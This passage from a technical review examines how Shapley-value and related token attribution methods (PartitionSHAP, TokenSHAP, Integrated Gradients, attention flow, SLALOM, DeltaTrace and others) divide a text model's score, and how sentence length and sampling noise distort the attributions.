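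In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) tested how stable estimated Shapley values are on Yelp business reviews and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, in experiments that first appeared in a 2023 paper. Token rankings became less stable as the inputs grew longer, which is a reason to use more samples for longer sentences.

### PartitionSHAP

PartitionSHAP saves calls by grouping tokens. The analyst first arranges the tokens in a tree, in which neighbouring tokens form small groups and small groups form larger ones. The calculation then works down the tree:

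1. Treat the two largest groups as two players and divide the total between them.
2. Divide each group's credit between its own two parts. Do this once with the other group entirely absent and once with it entirely present, and average the two results.
3. Continue down to single tokens, always adding or removing the groups outside as whole blocks.

If the tree for "not very good" first joins "not" and "very", the split is again −0.65 for the group and 0.35 for "good". The −0.65 is then divided by averaging the scores for "not" and "very" without "good" (−0.2 and 0) and with it (−1.25 and 0.15), which gives −0.725 for "not" and 0.075 for "very". If the tree joins "very" and "good" first instead, "not" gets −0.75, "very" gets 0.075 and "good" gets 0.375. Both sets of scores add up to −0.3 because each division preserves the group's total.

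Neither set matches the Shapley values, and extra calls won't make them match. The method computes an *Owen value*, a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups fixed in advance. Anyone who reports these attributions should therefore also report the tree that defines the groups. *SCAR* (2025) uses Owen values to reduce the number of calls to a reward model.

For a balanced tree, the full calculation takes ⅔(n² − 1) + 2 calls. The analyst can stop early and split each remaining group's credit evenly among its tokens, which does not change the total.

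| Method | Calls for 16 tokens | Calls for 64 tokens | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact formula | 65,536 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | Shapley value |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orders | 1,502 | 6,302 | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP, 200 sampled coalitions | 202 | 202 | Shapley value |
| PartitionSHAP, full balanced tree | 172 | 2,732 | Owen value |

*Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs*, a SHAP tutorial on a model that writes text, gives eight token values. Like the film-review attributions, they add up to the change in the score, apart from rounding (−0.537 against −0.536).

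Processing SHAP values after they are estimated can break the sum property. The ferret library, which explains text models, computes SHAP values with an explainer called "partition" in its code. It then gives a score of 0 to the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. If those tokens had nonzero SHAP values, the remaining scores no longer add up to the total.

### TokenSHAP

The methods above need a numerical score, which many chatbots don't provide. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, proposed a procedure that needs only the chatbot's written answers:

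1. Split the prompt into tokens and record the model's response to the full prompt.
2. Create n shorter prompts, each with one token missing, and add a random sample of other subsets of the tokens.
3. Record the model's response to each reduced prompt.
4. Measure the similarity of each response to the full response.
5. For each token, subtract the average similarity of the prompts without it from the average similarity of the prompts with it.
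6. Normalise the results.

The similarity in step 4 is the cosine between two TF-IDF vectors, which are lists of word counts, weighted so that words common to many texts count less. It equals 1 when the two responses use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 when they share none. It reflects wording more than meaning, so two long answers that differ only by the word "not" score close to 1, while a faithful paraphrase can score low. AgentSHAP applies the same idea to the tools a language model can call, but replaces the word counts with embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

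Each call also takes more computation than a classifier call, because the model has to write a whole answer. If the model picks its words at random, the same reduced prompt can produce different answers, which adds a second source of noise. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this in their adaptation for tables by reading the class probabilities directly.

### Why the averages give the Banzhaf value

Horovicz and Goldshmidt call the result of step 5 an estimated Shapley value. Suppose, however, that the random subsets are uniform, meaning that every subset of the tokens is equally likely. If token i is present, the other tokens then form each of their 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets with equal probability, and the same is true if i is absent. The expected difference between the two averages is therefore

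βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i. This is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to measure how often a voter's support decides an election. Researchers have since tried voting-power measures of this family as scores for feature importance, as *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) recounts.

The formula holds in the invented example. The four coalitions that contain "good" score 0.275 on average, and the four without it score −0.1. The difference, 0.375, is the Banzhaf value of "good", while its Shapley value is 0.367.

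The Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ much more in longer texts because they weight coalition sizes very differently. In a 20-token prompt, a token can join a coalition of 0 to 19 others. Coalitions of 7 to 12 others get 30% of the weight in the Shapley value and 83% in the Banzhaf value. The token's effect when no others are present gets a weight of 1/20 in the Shapley value and 1/524,288 in the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value therefore mostly measures how a token affects prompts with about half of their tokens missing.

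This measure is legitimate and satisfies every axiom except efficiency, so its results are not a division of the score. To get Shapley values from the same responses, an analyst can average a token's effects separately for each coalition size, then take the mean of those averages. For "good", the effect is 0.8 when it joins no other token, 0.4 on average when it joins one, and −0.1 when it joins two. The mean, 0.367, is its Shapley value.

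### What the leave-one-out prompts do to the estimate

TokenSHAP always includes the n prompts that lack exactly one token. Suppose it uses only these, and let dᵢ be the drop in similarity when token i alone is missing. The average with token i minus the average without it then simplifies to

n / (n − 1) × (dᵢ − d̄)

where d̄ is the average drop over all tokens. The tokens have the same ranking as under plain leave-one-out, the method that removes one token at a time and records the drop. But the values add up to zero before normalisation, whatever the total score is.

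The formula can rank words differently from their Shapley values. For "not very good", the drops are −1.3 for "not", 0.1 for "very" and −0.1 for "good", so the formula gives −1.3, 0.8 and 0.5. This puts "very" above "good", although the Shapley value of "very" is less than a fifth as large as that of "good".

Taken literally, the pseudocode in the July 2024 version of the paper never uses more than these n prompts. It sets the number of subsets to the smaller of n and a share of all subsets, so no random ones are ever added. This is probably a misprint for "the larger of", since the paper also reports tests with many random subsets.

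Mixing the two kinds of prompt introduces its own bias. Any given token appears in nearly all the leave-one-out prompts, and these prompts are nearly complete, so they raise the average similarity with the token much more than the average without it. In an invented 20-token prompt where every token adds 0.05 to the similarity, using 20 leave-one-out prompts and 40 uniform random subsets gives each token a score of about 0.23, almost five times its true effect. With 2,000 random subsets, the score falls to about 0.06. When effects add up, as they do here, every token's score is inflated by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

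Horovicz and Goldshmidt compared the sampled estimates with "true" Shapley values. With the leave-one-out prompts included, the similarity stayed fairly stable at low sampling ratios and improved from 0.4 upwards. They don't give the formula for the true values. If they used the same difference of averages over all subsets, the test measured how quickly the method approaches the Banzhaf value.

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) cites the TokenSHAP paper for the claim that leave-one-out alone reaches a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. That figure does not appear in the text of the TokenSHAP paper, and the paper's test used cosine similarity, a much weaker standard than correlation when the values are positive. For example, the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71 but a correlation of −1.

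### The injected-word test

In the TokenSHAP paper's main experiment, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words at random places in prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chatbots. They checked whether TokenSHAP gave the inserted words less importance than the original ones. They ran the same check on random scores and on token ratings from Llama 3, which they prompted with examples.

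| Method | Mean importance of original words minus inserted words | Same difference in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.017 | −0.017 |
| Prompted Llama 3 | 0.019 | −0.001 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 | 0.011 |

Random scores don't depend on which words were inserted, so the expected difference between original and inserted words within a prompt is zero. One possible cause of the 0.017 difference is prompt length. If the scores in each prompt add up to 1, words in longer prompts get lower scores on average, and inserting words makes a prompt longer. The paper describes applying the methods to both regular and injected prompts. Suppose the original words came from both kinds, with 10 words in a regular prompt and 15 after injection. The average score would be 0.083 for original words and 0.067 for inserted ones, a difference of 0.017 even though the scores are random. These lengths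 are invented, and the close match is a coincidence.

The standard deviations count against this explanation. Scores in shorter prompts would also vary more, so the original words should have the larger standard deviation, but they have the smaller one when the scores are random. Chance in a small sample could explain both numbers. The paper doesn't report the number of prompts or a margin of error.

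Whatever the cause, 0.017 is a better point of comparison than zero. TokenSHAP exceeds it by 0.016, about half of its reported difference, and the prompted model exceeds it by only 0.002. This is weak evidence that TokenSHAP detects irrelevant words. An inserted word could also confuse the model and change its answer, and a high score for that word would then be correct.

### The missing normalisation formula

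Horovicz and Goldshmidt write that they normalise the values to make them comparable across inputs and models, but they give no formula. The TokenSHAP package's description doesn't give one either. Two programs that build on the method use different rules:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| Adaptation for financial news, with TokenSHAP's copyright notice | (φᵢ − min) / (max − min) |
| Chaudhary and colleagues' adaptation for tables | (φᵢ − min) / Σ (φⱼ − min) |

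The first rule gives the top token 1 in every prompt, and the second makes the scores add up to 1. The small differences in the injected-word test seem to fit the second rule better, but this is only an inference. Both rules give 0 to the token with the lowest value, even if that token had a large effect. Without knowing which rule was used, a reader can't tell what a TokenSHAP score of 0.2 means or meaningfully compare scores from different programs.

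### Longer prompts

A fixed sampling ratio reduces the number of calls, but that number still roughly doubles with each extra player. For 8 tools at a ratio of 0.5, AgentSHAP needs about 130 calls instead of 256. For a 20-token prompt, even a ratio of 0.1 means over 100,000 responses. A fixed limit on the number of coalitions works better. Chaudhary and colleagues stop at 800, about 5% of the possible coalitions for a table row with 14 fields.

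Horovicz ran AgentSHAP three times on nine prompts and reported an average cosine similarity of 0.945 between runs. The model had only three tools, which form eight coalitions, so the result gives little indication of the error for a prompt with hundreds of tokens.

Other methods reduce the computation by using the structure of the problem. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023) developed TextGenSHAP for inputs of thousands of tokens and cut the time for token-level explanations from hours to minutes. Chaudhary and colleagues describe SPEX, a 2025 method that handles about 1,000 features with a sparse Fourier transform. This technique can recover a function from relatively few samples if only a few feature combinations matter.

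*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling. It stores each token of the source text with the words before it, then searches for the stored entries most similar to the point where the model produced its answer. An efficient formula gives exact Shapley values for this nearest-neighbour search, but the search is a different game from removing tokens and running the language model again.

Yang trained a separate model to predict Shapley values, so each text needs one model call instead of many. The model learned efficiently from as little as 10% of the training data. When Yang removed tokens in order of predicted importance, the explanations were more faithful than those from KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than those from methods that need more computation. Exact values were infeasible to compute, so Yang measured the accuracy of the predictions against permutation sampling with 25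 orders. That reference is noisy, so even a perfect estimator would not match it exactly.

The exact calculation may be better for short texts. According to the documentation of MLLM-SHAP, a package for models that process several kinds of input, the package's approximations can fail on very short inputs because they run out of distinct coalitions to sample. A ten-token sentence has only 1,024 coalitions, and scoring them all removes the sampling error.

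## How do other attribution methods divide the same score?

Attribution methods other than the Shapley value also give each token a number, often computed from fewer versions of the text or from the model's internal values. Not all divide the whole score, and some divide a different quantity.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one token at a time from the full text and records the change in the score:

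LOOᵢ = v(all tokens) − v(all tokens except i)

A text of n tokens takes n + 1 model calls. In the invented example "not very good", the attributions are −1.3 for "not", 0.1 for "very" and −0.1 for "good". They add up to −1.3 instead of −0.3, and the attribution for "good" is negative although its Shapley value is 0.367.

The negative sign correctly shows that deleting "good" from this text would raise the score by 0.1. But leave-one-out measures only the effect of adding a token last, while the Shapley value also counts the effect of adding it first or second.

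The leave-one-out attributions don't add up to the score because some effects depend on several tokens at once. "Not" and "good" together contribute −1.0, and removing either word removes this effect, so leave-one-out assigns the full −1.0 to each. It also counts the −0.1 shared by all three words three times. The attributions add up to the score only if there are no shared effects or the extra amounts happen to cancel.

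Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, describe the case where two parts of an input play the same critical role and either one is enough. Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "superb" or "brilliant", and 0 otherwise. If the review contains both words, removing either one doesn't change the score, so leave-one-out gives each word zero. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

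### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, before processing it. Software can calculate the slope of the score with respect to each of these numbers. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the products for each token:

GIᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ × ∂F/∂xᵢₖ

F is the score as a function of the embeddings, and xᵢₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of token i. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. If F is linear, the attributions add up to the score minus the score for all-zero embeddings, but in general they don't. For example, when a classifier is almost certain of its answer, small changes to the embeddings hardly affect the probability, so every token can get an attribution close to zero.

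Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x′ᵢₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢₖ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because multiplying each slope at a point on the line by the total change in its number, and adding up the products for all tokens, gives the rate at which the score changes with α at that point. Integrating this rate gives the whole change in the score.

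In practice, software uses a limited number of points, so the sum is only approximate. The argument also fails if the score jumps along the way. Such jumps may explain part of the large error that Nguyen found in a model that could switch between its expert sub-networks.

The "not very good" example shows how these methods relate to the others. Let a, b and c be the amounts of "not", "very" and "good" that are present, from 0 to 1. This formula reproduces all eight coalition scores:

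F = −0.2a + 0.8c − 1.0ac + 0.2bc − 0.1abc

At the full text, the slopes are −1.3, 0.1 and −0.1, so gradient times input gives the same result as leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients raises all three amounts together from 0 to 1. When each amount is α, the slope for "good" is 0.8 − 0.8α − 0.1α². Its average from α = 0 to 1 is 0.367, which equals the Shapley value for "good".

| Method | "not" | "very" | "good" | Sum |
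|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.733 | 0.067 | 0.367 | −0.3 |
| Leave-one-out | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Gradient times input, for this formula | −1.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Integrated Gradients, for this formula | −0.733 | 0.067 | 0.367 | −0.3 |

These matches depend on the formula being linear in each token's amount when the other amounts are held fixed. In a real model, the coalition scores don't determine the score for a token at half strength, so Integrated Gradients and Shapley values generally differ, even with the same baseline and total.

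### Attention flow

Attention weights measure how much each position in a text draws on the others. People sometimes use them as importance scores. The weights for each receiving position are never negative and add up to 1. In 2020, Abnar and Zuidema proposed a refinement called attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes between the model's layers and finds the largest flow the whole network of pipes can carry. A token's score is the amount that flows through it.

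Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that these flows are Shapley values if all the players are in the same layer. In their game, v(S) is the total flow when only the tokens in S can carry flow. The algorithm runs only once, on the full network, and blocking a token doesn't reroute any flow. Blocking a token therefore reduces the total by that token's own flow, whichever other tokens are present, so its Shapley value, which is the average reduction, equals its flow.

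The result is less informative than it sounds, because any list of numbers is the Shapley value of some game. For example, if three tokens are assigned the numbers 5, 2 and −1, and each coalition's score is the sum of its members' numbers, then the Shapley values are 5, 2 and −1. Raw attention weights would also be Shapley values if they stayed fixed when tokens were removed. To prove that they can't be, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that a removed token's weight is redistributed among the remaining tokens. They also claim that leave-one-out values can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases, but in their flow game, each token's leave-one-out value equals its flow, which is also its Shapley value.

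The flow game also doesn't divide the sentence score. In a classifier that predicts from a single position, as BERT does, the attention weights for that position add up to 1, and the layers below can always carry that amount. The total flow is therefore 1 whether a review is enthusiastic or hostile. Flows also can't be negative, so attention flow can't show that "not" lowers a sentiment score.

For the same reason, a token with zero flow is a null player only in the flow game, which means only that it adds nothing to the flow. The null-player axiom therefore doesn't support Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's suggestion that if a token has flow in one layer but none in the next, the model has already extracted all its information about the label.

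### SLALOM and the limits of one number per token

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, raise a broader objection to giving each token a single number. An additive model gives each token a fixed weight, which may depend on its position, and adds up the weights:

F = b + Σ wᵢ(tᵢ)

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, provably can't compute a sum of word weights except in trivial cases. The proof covers transformers that have no information about word positions. When a text repeats one word, attention takes a weighted average of identical vectors, which gives the same vector however many copies there are. The output for "perfect" is therefore the same as for "perfect perfect perfect", whereas an additive model would add the word's weight each time.

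Practical models have position information, so in principle they could count the words. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size can't learn to do this in general. To test this, they generated texts from ten words with known weights, set the log-odds of each label to the sum of the word weights, and trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify the texts. When they repeated "perfect" more times, the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, while simple fully connected networks followed the sum fairly well.

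Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value u and an importance s:

F = Σ αᵢuᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The value is the score the token would get alone, and the importance determines that score's weight in the average. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words outweighed it.

Under this formula, adding a token changes the score by αᵢ × (uᵢ − F_rest), where F_rest is the score of the text without that token. Suppose "decent" has a value of 1, "superb" 3 and "awful" −2, all with equal importance. Adding "decent" to "superb" lowers the score from 3 to 2, and adding it to "awful" raises the score from −2 to −0.5, so no single number for "decent" can predict both changes.

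This is a good reason not to treat an attribution as a prediction of the effect of removing the token. Shapley values are still valid, because they are averages and the axioms apply to any value function, additive or not. In the repeated-word test, the true weight of "perfect" in the data was 1.5, but KernelSHAP's estimates were too high for short texts and too low for long ones. If the model's output stays constant as copies are added, each copy gets a smaller share. The Shapley values then correctly divide the model's output, but they don't recover the weights that generated the data.

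Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from real reviews and used each method to predict the change in the model's output. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than the next-best method's. The test favours SLALOM because they fitted this version of it to texts with tokens removed, and because it gives each token two numbers.

SLALOM had no such advantage in a test that only ranked the tokens. The test combined SLALOM's two numbers for each token into one, uᵢ × exp(sᵢ), and added tokens to film reviews in order of their attributions. SLALOM and SHAP both had an average error of 0.032, compared with 0.094 for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to altered texts, and 0.502 for Integrated Gradients. One number per token may therefore be enough to rank tokens but not to predict the size of their effects. The three models tested date from 2018 and 2019, so the figures may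 not apply to current ones.

### Coalitions that follow grammar

Many coalitions in the Shapley formula are ungrammatical fragments. Two methods use a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to decide which words to add or remove together.

*SyntaxShap* (2024) arranges the words in a dependency tree, where each word is attached to the word it modifies. A coalition can include words from one level of the tree only if it includes every word from the levels above. A token's attribution is the unweighted average of its effects when it joins the permitted coalitions at its own level and above.

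Suppose that "not" and "very" both attach to "good". "Good" can join only the empty coalition, so it gets 0.8. "Not" can join the empty coalition, "good" and "very good", where its effects are −0.2, −1.2 and −1.3, so it gets their average, −0.9. "Very" gets 0.1 by the same method. The three scores add up to 0 instead of −0.3.

The method therefore doesn't satisfy efficiency. It keeps the null-player property and additivity, but preserves symmetry only between words at the same level. Efficiency fails because the method takes a plain average over the permitted coalitions. Averaging instead over all orders in which "good" arrives first would give "good" 0.8, "not" −1.25 and "very" 0.15, which add up to −0.3 again. The *SyntaxShap* paper says efficiency fails because adding a word can lower the score. This can't be the reason, because adding "not" lowers the score in this example and the ordinary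 Shapley values still add up.

The paper tested several methods on general factual statements, such as "Studio executive is an employee of a film". It kept the half of the words with the highest scores and measured the total fall in the probabilities of the model's ten likeliest next words. Lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.572 | 0.711 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.257 | 0.760 |
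| Sampled Shapley values | 0.283 | 0.786 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.350 | 0.638 |

Leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values are the two best methods on GPT-2, but they do worse than random scores on Mistral. Sensible attributions seem unlikely to do worse than random ones, so there may be a problem with the test or the implementation. SyntaxShap's lead on Mistral is therefore weak evidence that using grammar improves the attributions.

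*GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) divides a sentence into nested phrases and runs KernelSHAP separately at each level, from single words to the whole sentence, treating each phrase as one player. For "not very good", the single words get their usual Shapley values. At the next level, "not" gets −0.75 and the phrase "very good" gets 0.45. At the top level, the full text gets −0.3.

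GrammarSHAP satisfies all four axioms within each level, because each level is an ordinary Shapley game with its own players. But a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. "Very good" gets 0.45 as a phrase, while its two words add up to 0.433. PartitionSHAP's Owen values avoid this mismatch.

Mosca and colleagues found that GrammarSHAP took an average of 183 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for PartitionSHAP and 3,554 seconds for running KernelSHAP on single words and adding up the results. Much of GrammarSHAP's time saving came from replacing absent words with mask tokens instead of words from background texts. The researchers judged the explanations only by comparing examples, so they did not measure whether GrammarSHAP's extra running time produces better explanations than PartitionSHAP's.

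### Probabilistic Attribution

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, keep a model's response fixed and measure how much each prompt token affects its probability:

Aᵢ = log [ P(response given the full prompt) / P(response given the prompt with token i unknown) ]

The second probability is a weighted average of the response's probability with each token in the model's vocabulary placed in position i. Tokens that fit the rest of the prompt better get more weight. The model predicts tokens only from left to right, so the method uses Bayes' rule to account for the words after position i.

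This is a form of leave-one-out in which the model supplies the replacements. It doesn't require a hand-picked baseline, but the attributions don't add up to a fixed total. An attribution near zero can mean that the token doesn't matter for the response, or that the rest of the prompt already implies the token. In "San Francisco", both words could get attributions near zero because each is easy to predict from the other.

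A negative attribution means the response would be more probable, on average, if the token were unknown. In one prompt, a text about the Cassini space probe began with the label "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct split into two tokens. The second token, "age", had a negative attribution, and the model's response was confused. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the response became more coherent.

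With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the method requires about a million calculations of the response's probability for a 20-token prompt, almost as many as exact Shapley values require. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that using only the most probable replacements could reduce this number.

One paper compares its method with five others, including Gradient SHAP, on six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at points between a baseline and the input. The paper reports that its method did better than the others, or nearly as well, in most cases on four tests of faithfulness. However, it uses only seven prompts and presents the results as charts without exact figures, so the comparison doesn't establish an advantage over Gradient SHAP.

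### DeltaTrace

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, also keep the response fixed, but they divide a single difference among the tokens:

ΔF = log P(response given the original prompt) − log P(response given the prompt with the selected tokens masked)

These methods run the model on both prompts and compare its internal numbers. Then they work backwards from ΔF, dividing the change in each operation's output among that operation's inputs. For example, suppose the model multiplies an attention weight by another number. If the weight rises from 0.2 on the masked prompt to 0.6 on the original, and the other number rises from 1 to 2, the product rises from 0.2 to 1.2.

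DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each input by the average of the other input's two values. The weight gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the other number gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which add up to the full change of 1.0. Multiplying each change by the slope at the original prompt would give 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4.

Each operation preserves the total in this way, so the token attributions add up to ΔF. The split in the example is also the Shapley value for two players. But the token attributions for a whole prompt are not Shapley values in general, because the method never scores the coalitions between the original prompt and the masked one.

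Liang and colleagues tested seven methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples from 13 tasks. They masked the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the response's log-probability fell. DeltaTrace did best on 10 tasks. FlashTrace, another 2026 method, did best on the other three, which all required retrieving several items at once.

None of the seven methods estimates Shapley values. The closest is a perturbation method that, like leave-one-out, measures the effects of separate masks. DeltaTrace did better than this method on all 13 tasks. On mathematics problems, it scored 0.232 against 0.380, where lower is better. The test may favour DeltaTrace, because it used the same mask token that DeltaTrace uses to compute attributions.

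Another test avoided this problem by checking whether the methods could find relevant sentences hidden among distractors. When the question asked for two items, the highest-scoring 10% of tokens contained 67% of the relevant text under DeltaTrace, 46% under FlashTrace and 39% under the perturbation method. When it asked for eight, the figures fell to 14%, 8% and 1%.

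## Why does sentence length change a token's weight?

Efficiency fixes the sum of the attributions, so it also fixes their average. For a text of n tokens:

(1/n) × Σ φᵢ = [ v(all tokens) − v(no tokens) ] / n

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 90% probability of being positive and gives the baseline 40%. The average attribution is 0.05 if the review has 10 tokens and 0.0025 if it has 200. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so the average in a 200-token text can't exceed 0.005.

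The formula applies only to the signed average, in which positive and negative attributions cancel, so a long text can still contain large attributions of both signs. A particular word does not necessarily lose weight as the text around it grows, because that depends on how the model combines the tokens.

### Scores that add up, average out or saturate

In an additive score, token i adds the same amount wᵢ to every coalition, so its Shapley value is wᵢ in a text of any length. Longer texts have a larger total to divide among their tokens.

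*SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) describes a small retrieval model that matches each query token to the most similar token in a document. It multiplies each similarity by a learned weight between 0 and 1 and adds up the results, so the score grows linearly with query length. The paper also defines a version that divides this sum by the total weight, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. A query token that contributes 0.5 to the sum then contributes 0.05 if the weights total 10, and 0.0125 if they total 40. These contributions are approximate attributions, because removing a query token also changes how the model represents the others.

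Many classifiers and sentence encoders average over tokens, which is called mean pooling. If the model averages fixed token amounts wᵢ over a text of n tokens, and absent tokens stay in the text as masks that contribute zero, adding token i always changes the score by wᵢ/n, so its Shapley value is wᵢ/n. A word in a 40-token text therefore gets a quarter of the weight it would get in a 10-token text, although the model processes it in the same way.

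*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) derives the same factor for models that compare writing styles. Under mean pooling, the slope of the similarity score with respect to each token's final vector contains the factor 1/m, where m is the number of tokens. This result covers only the last step of the model. Earlier layers mix information between tokens, so attributions to the input words need not shrink exactly as 1/m.

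Deleting absent tokens gives a different result, because the model then averages over fewer tokens. If the empty text scores 0, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/n) × [ wᵢ + (Hₙ − 1) × (wᵢ − w̄) ]

where w̄ is the average amount for the other tokens and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The first term comes from the orders in which token i arrives first and raises the score from 0 to wᵢ. If s tokens are already present, its arrival changes the average by 1/(s + 1) of the difference between wᵢ and their average, and adding these fractions gives Hₙ − 1. For the two-token text with amounts 4 and 1, the formula gives 2.75 and −0.25, as before. Hₙ grows slowly, from 2.93 for 10 tokens to 5.19 for 100, so an important token's weight still falls with length, but more slowly than 1/n.

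A score can also saturate, as in the example where either "superb" or "brilliant" was enough for a score of 1. With k such words, each is equally likely to be added first and change the score, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k. Adding 200 neutral words doesn't change these values, but a longer review often contains more praise, which lowers the value of each favourable word.

Probabilities saturate more gradually. Suppose each favourable word adds 1 to the log-odds, starting from 0. Each word's Shapley value in log-odds is then 1, however many there are. In probability, it is 0.23 for a single word, 0.10 for each of five words and 0.025 for each of twenty. The same classifier therefore shows a length effect in probability but not in log-odds.

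The next table compares the cases for a hypothetical token with an amount of 0.5. All other tokens are neutral, except in the last row, where one in every ten tokens is a favourable word.

| Type of score | Weight among 10 tokens | Weight among 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average, with masks kept in place | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Average, with absent tokens deleted | 0.146 | 0.026 |
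| 0.5 if any favourable word is present | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Multiplying every attribution by n would correct the second row but make the first wrong. No single correction for length works for all models. A real model can even behave like a sum for some words and saturate for others. In the repeated-word test by Leemann and colleagues, the transformers behaved more like averages than sums.

### When length changes the total

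The sentence score can depend on length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) tested this directly by cutting 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and measuring the average similarity between the comments' embeddings at each length. The comments, authors and topics were the same at every length. From 10 words to 150, the similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with the language model DeBERTa, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, a model built to embed sentences.

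The embeddings of longer comments also lay closer to the collection's average direction. This similarity had a correlation with the logarithm of length of 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE. Such a similarity score therefore partly measures length, which affects any attempt to divide it among the words. Subtracting the collection's average embedding did not solve the problem for DeBERTa, because the similarity then followed a U-shaped curve as length increased.

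The total attribution grows far more slowly than the number of words. With a baseline of zero, a score of 0.904 for a 10-word text would give an average of 0.090 per word, while a score of 0.968 for a 150-word text would give 0.006. The total is the score minus the baseline, and the baseline can also change with length, as it did for the fully masked film reviews in the SHAP tutorial.

### How estimation noise adds to the bias

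Exact Shapley values for an additive score don't depend on sentence length, but noise in the estimates can still make normalised weights fall as the sentence gets longer. Suppose one token is worth 0.5 and all the others are worth zero, but every estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. L1 normalisation divides each attribution by the sum of the absolute attributions. Without noise, the important token has a share of 1 at any length.

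With noise, each irrelevant token adds the absolute size of its error to the divisor. The average absolute error is 0.01 × √(2/π), or about 0.008. With m irrelevant tokens, and ignoring the small error in the important token itself, the share is about

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.008m)

The important token's normalised weight is 0.86 with 10 irrelevant tokens and 0.24 with 200. Its score before normalising is still 0.5, and a typical error is a fiftieth of that, but the absolute values of the 200 errors add up to 1.6. Requiring the attributions to have the correct total doesn't help, because positive and negative errors cancel in the plain sum but not in the sum of absolute values.

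The standard deviation would have to fall to 0.0005, a twentieth of its original size, to keep the share at 0.86 among 200 irrelevant tokens. Permutation sampling would need 400 times as many token orders to achieve this, if a token's effect varies equally in both texts. Each order also takes about 20 times as many model calls in the longer text, so the total number of calls rises about 8,000-fold.

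Permutation sampling gives exactly zero to a token that never changes the score, so its noise comes from tokens whose effects vary with context, or from a model that gives random outputs. KernelSHAP with sampled coalitions can give such a token a nonzero value if other tokens affect the score jointly.

The stability experiments that Yang later included in *Beyond Surface Alignment* show how large the noise can be. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained BERT classifiers on 500 examples from each dataset, using five random seeds. They computed the Spearman correlation between the token rankings from different seeds:

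| Method | Yelp reviews | MNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The decline in agreement for longer inputs was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small sample of coalitions misses some of the many words and phrases in a long text that can affect the label. Part of the decline may be harmless, because a long text has more tokens with values near zero, and their order hardly matters. But the most important tokens were unstable too. With 200 samples on Yelp, two runs shared an average of only 1.1 of their top five tokens.

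Permutation sampling was the only method that was more stable on Yelp, which has longer texts, than on MNLI. It makes more model calls for longer texts, whereas KernelSHAP can use the same number for every text. A study that uses 200 KernelSHAP samples per text therefore has noisier attributions for its long texts. The noise increases the sum of the absolute scores, so L1 normalisation gives the important words lower weights.

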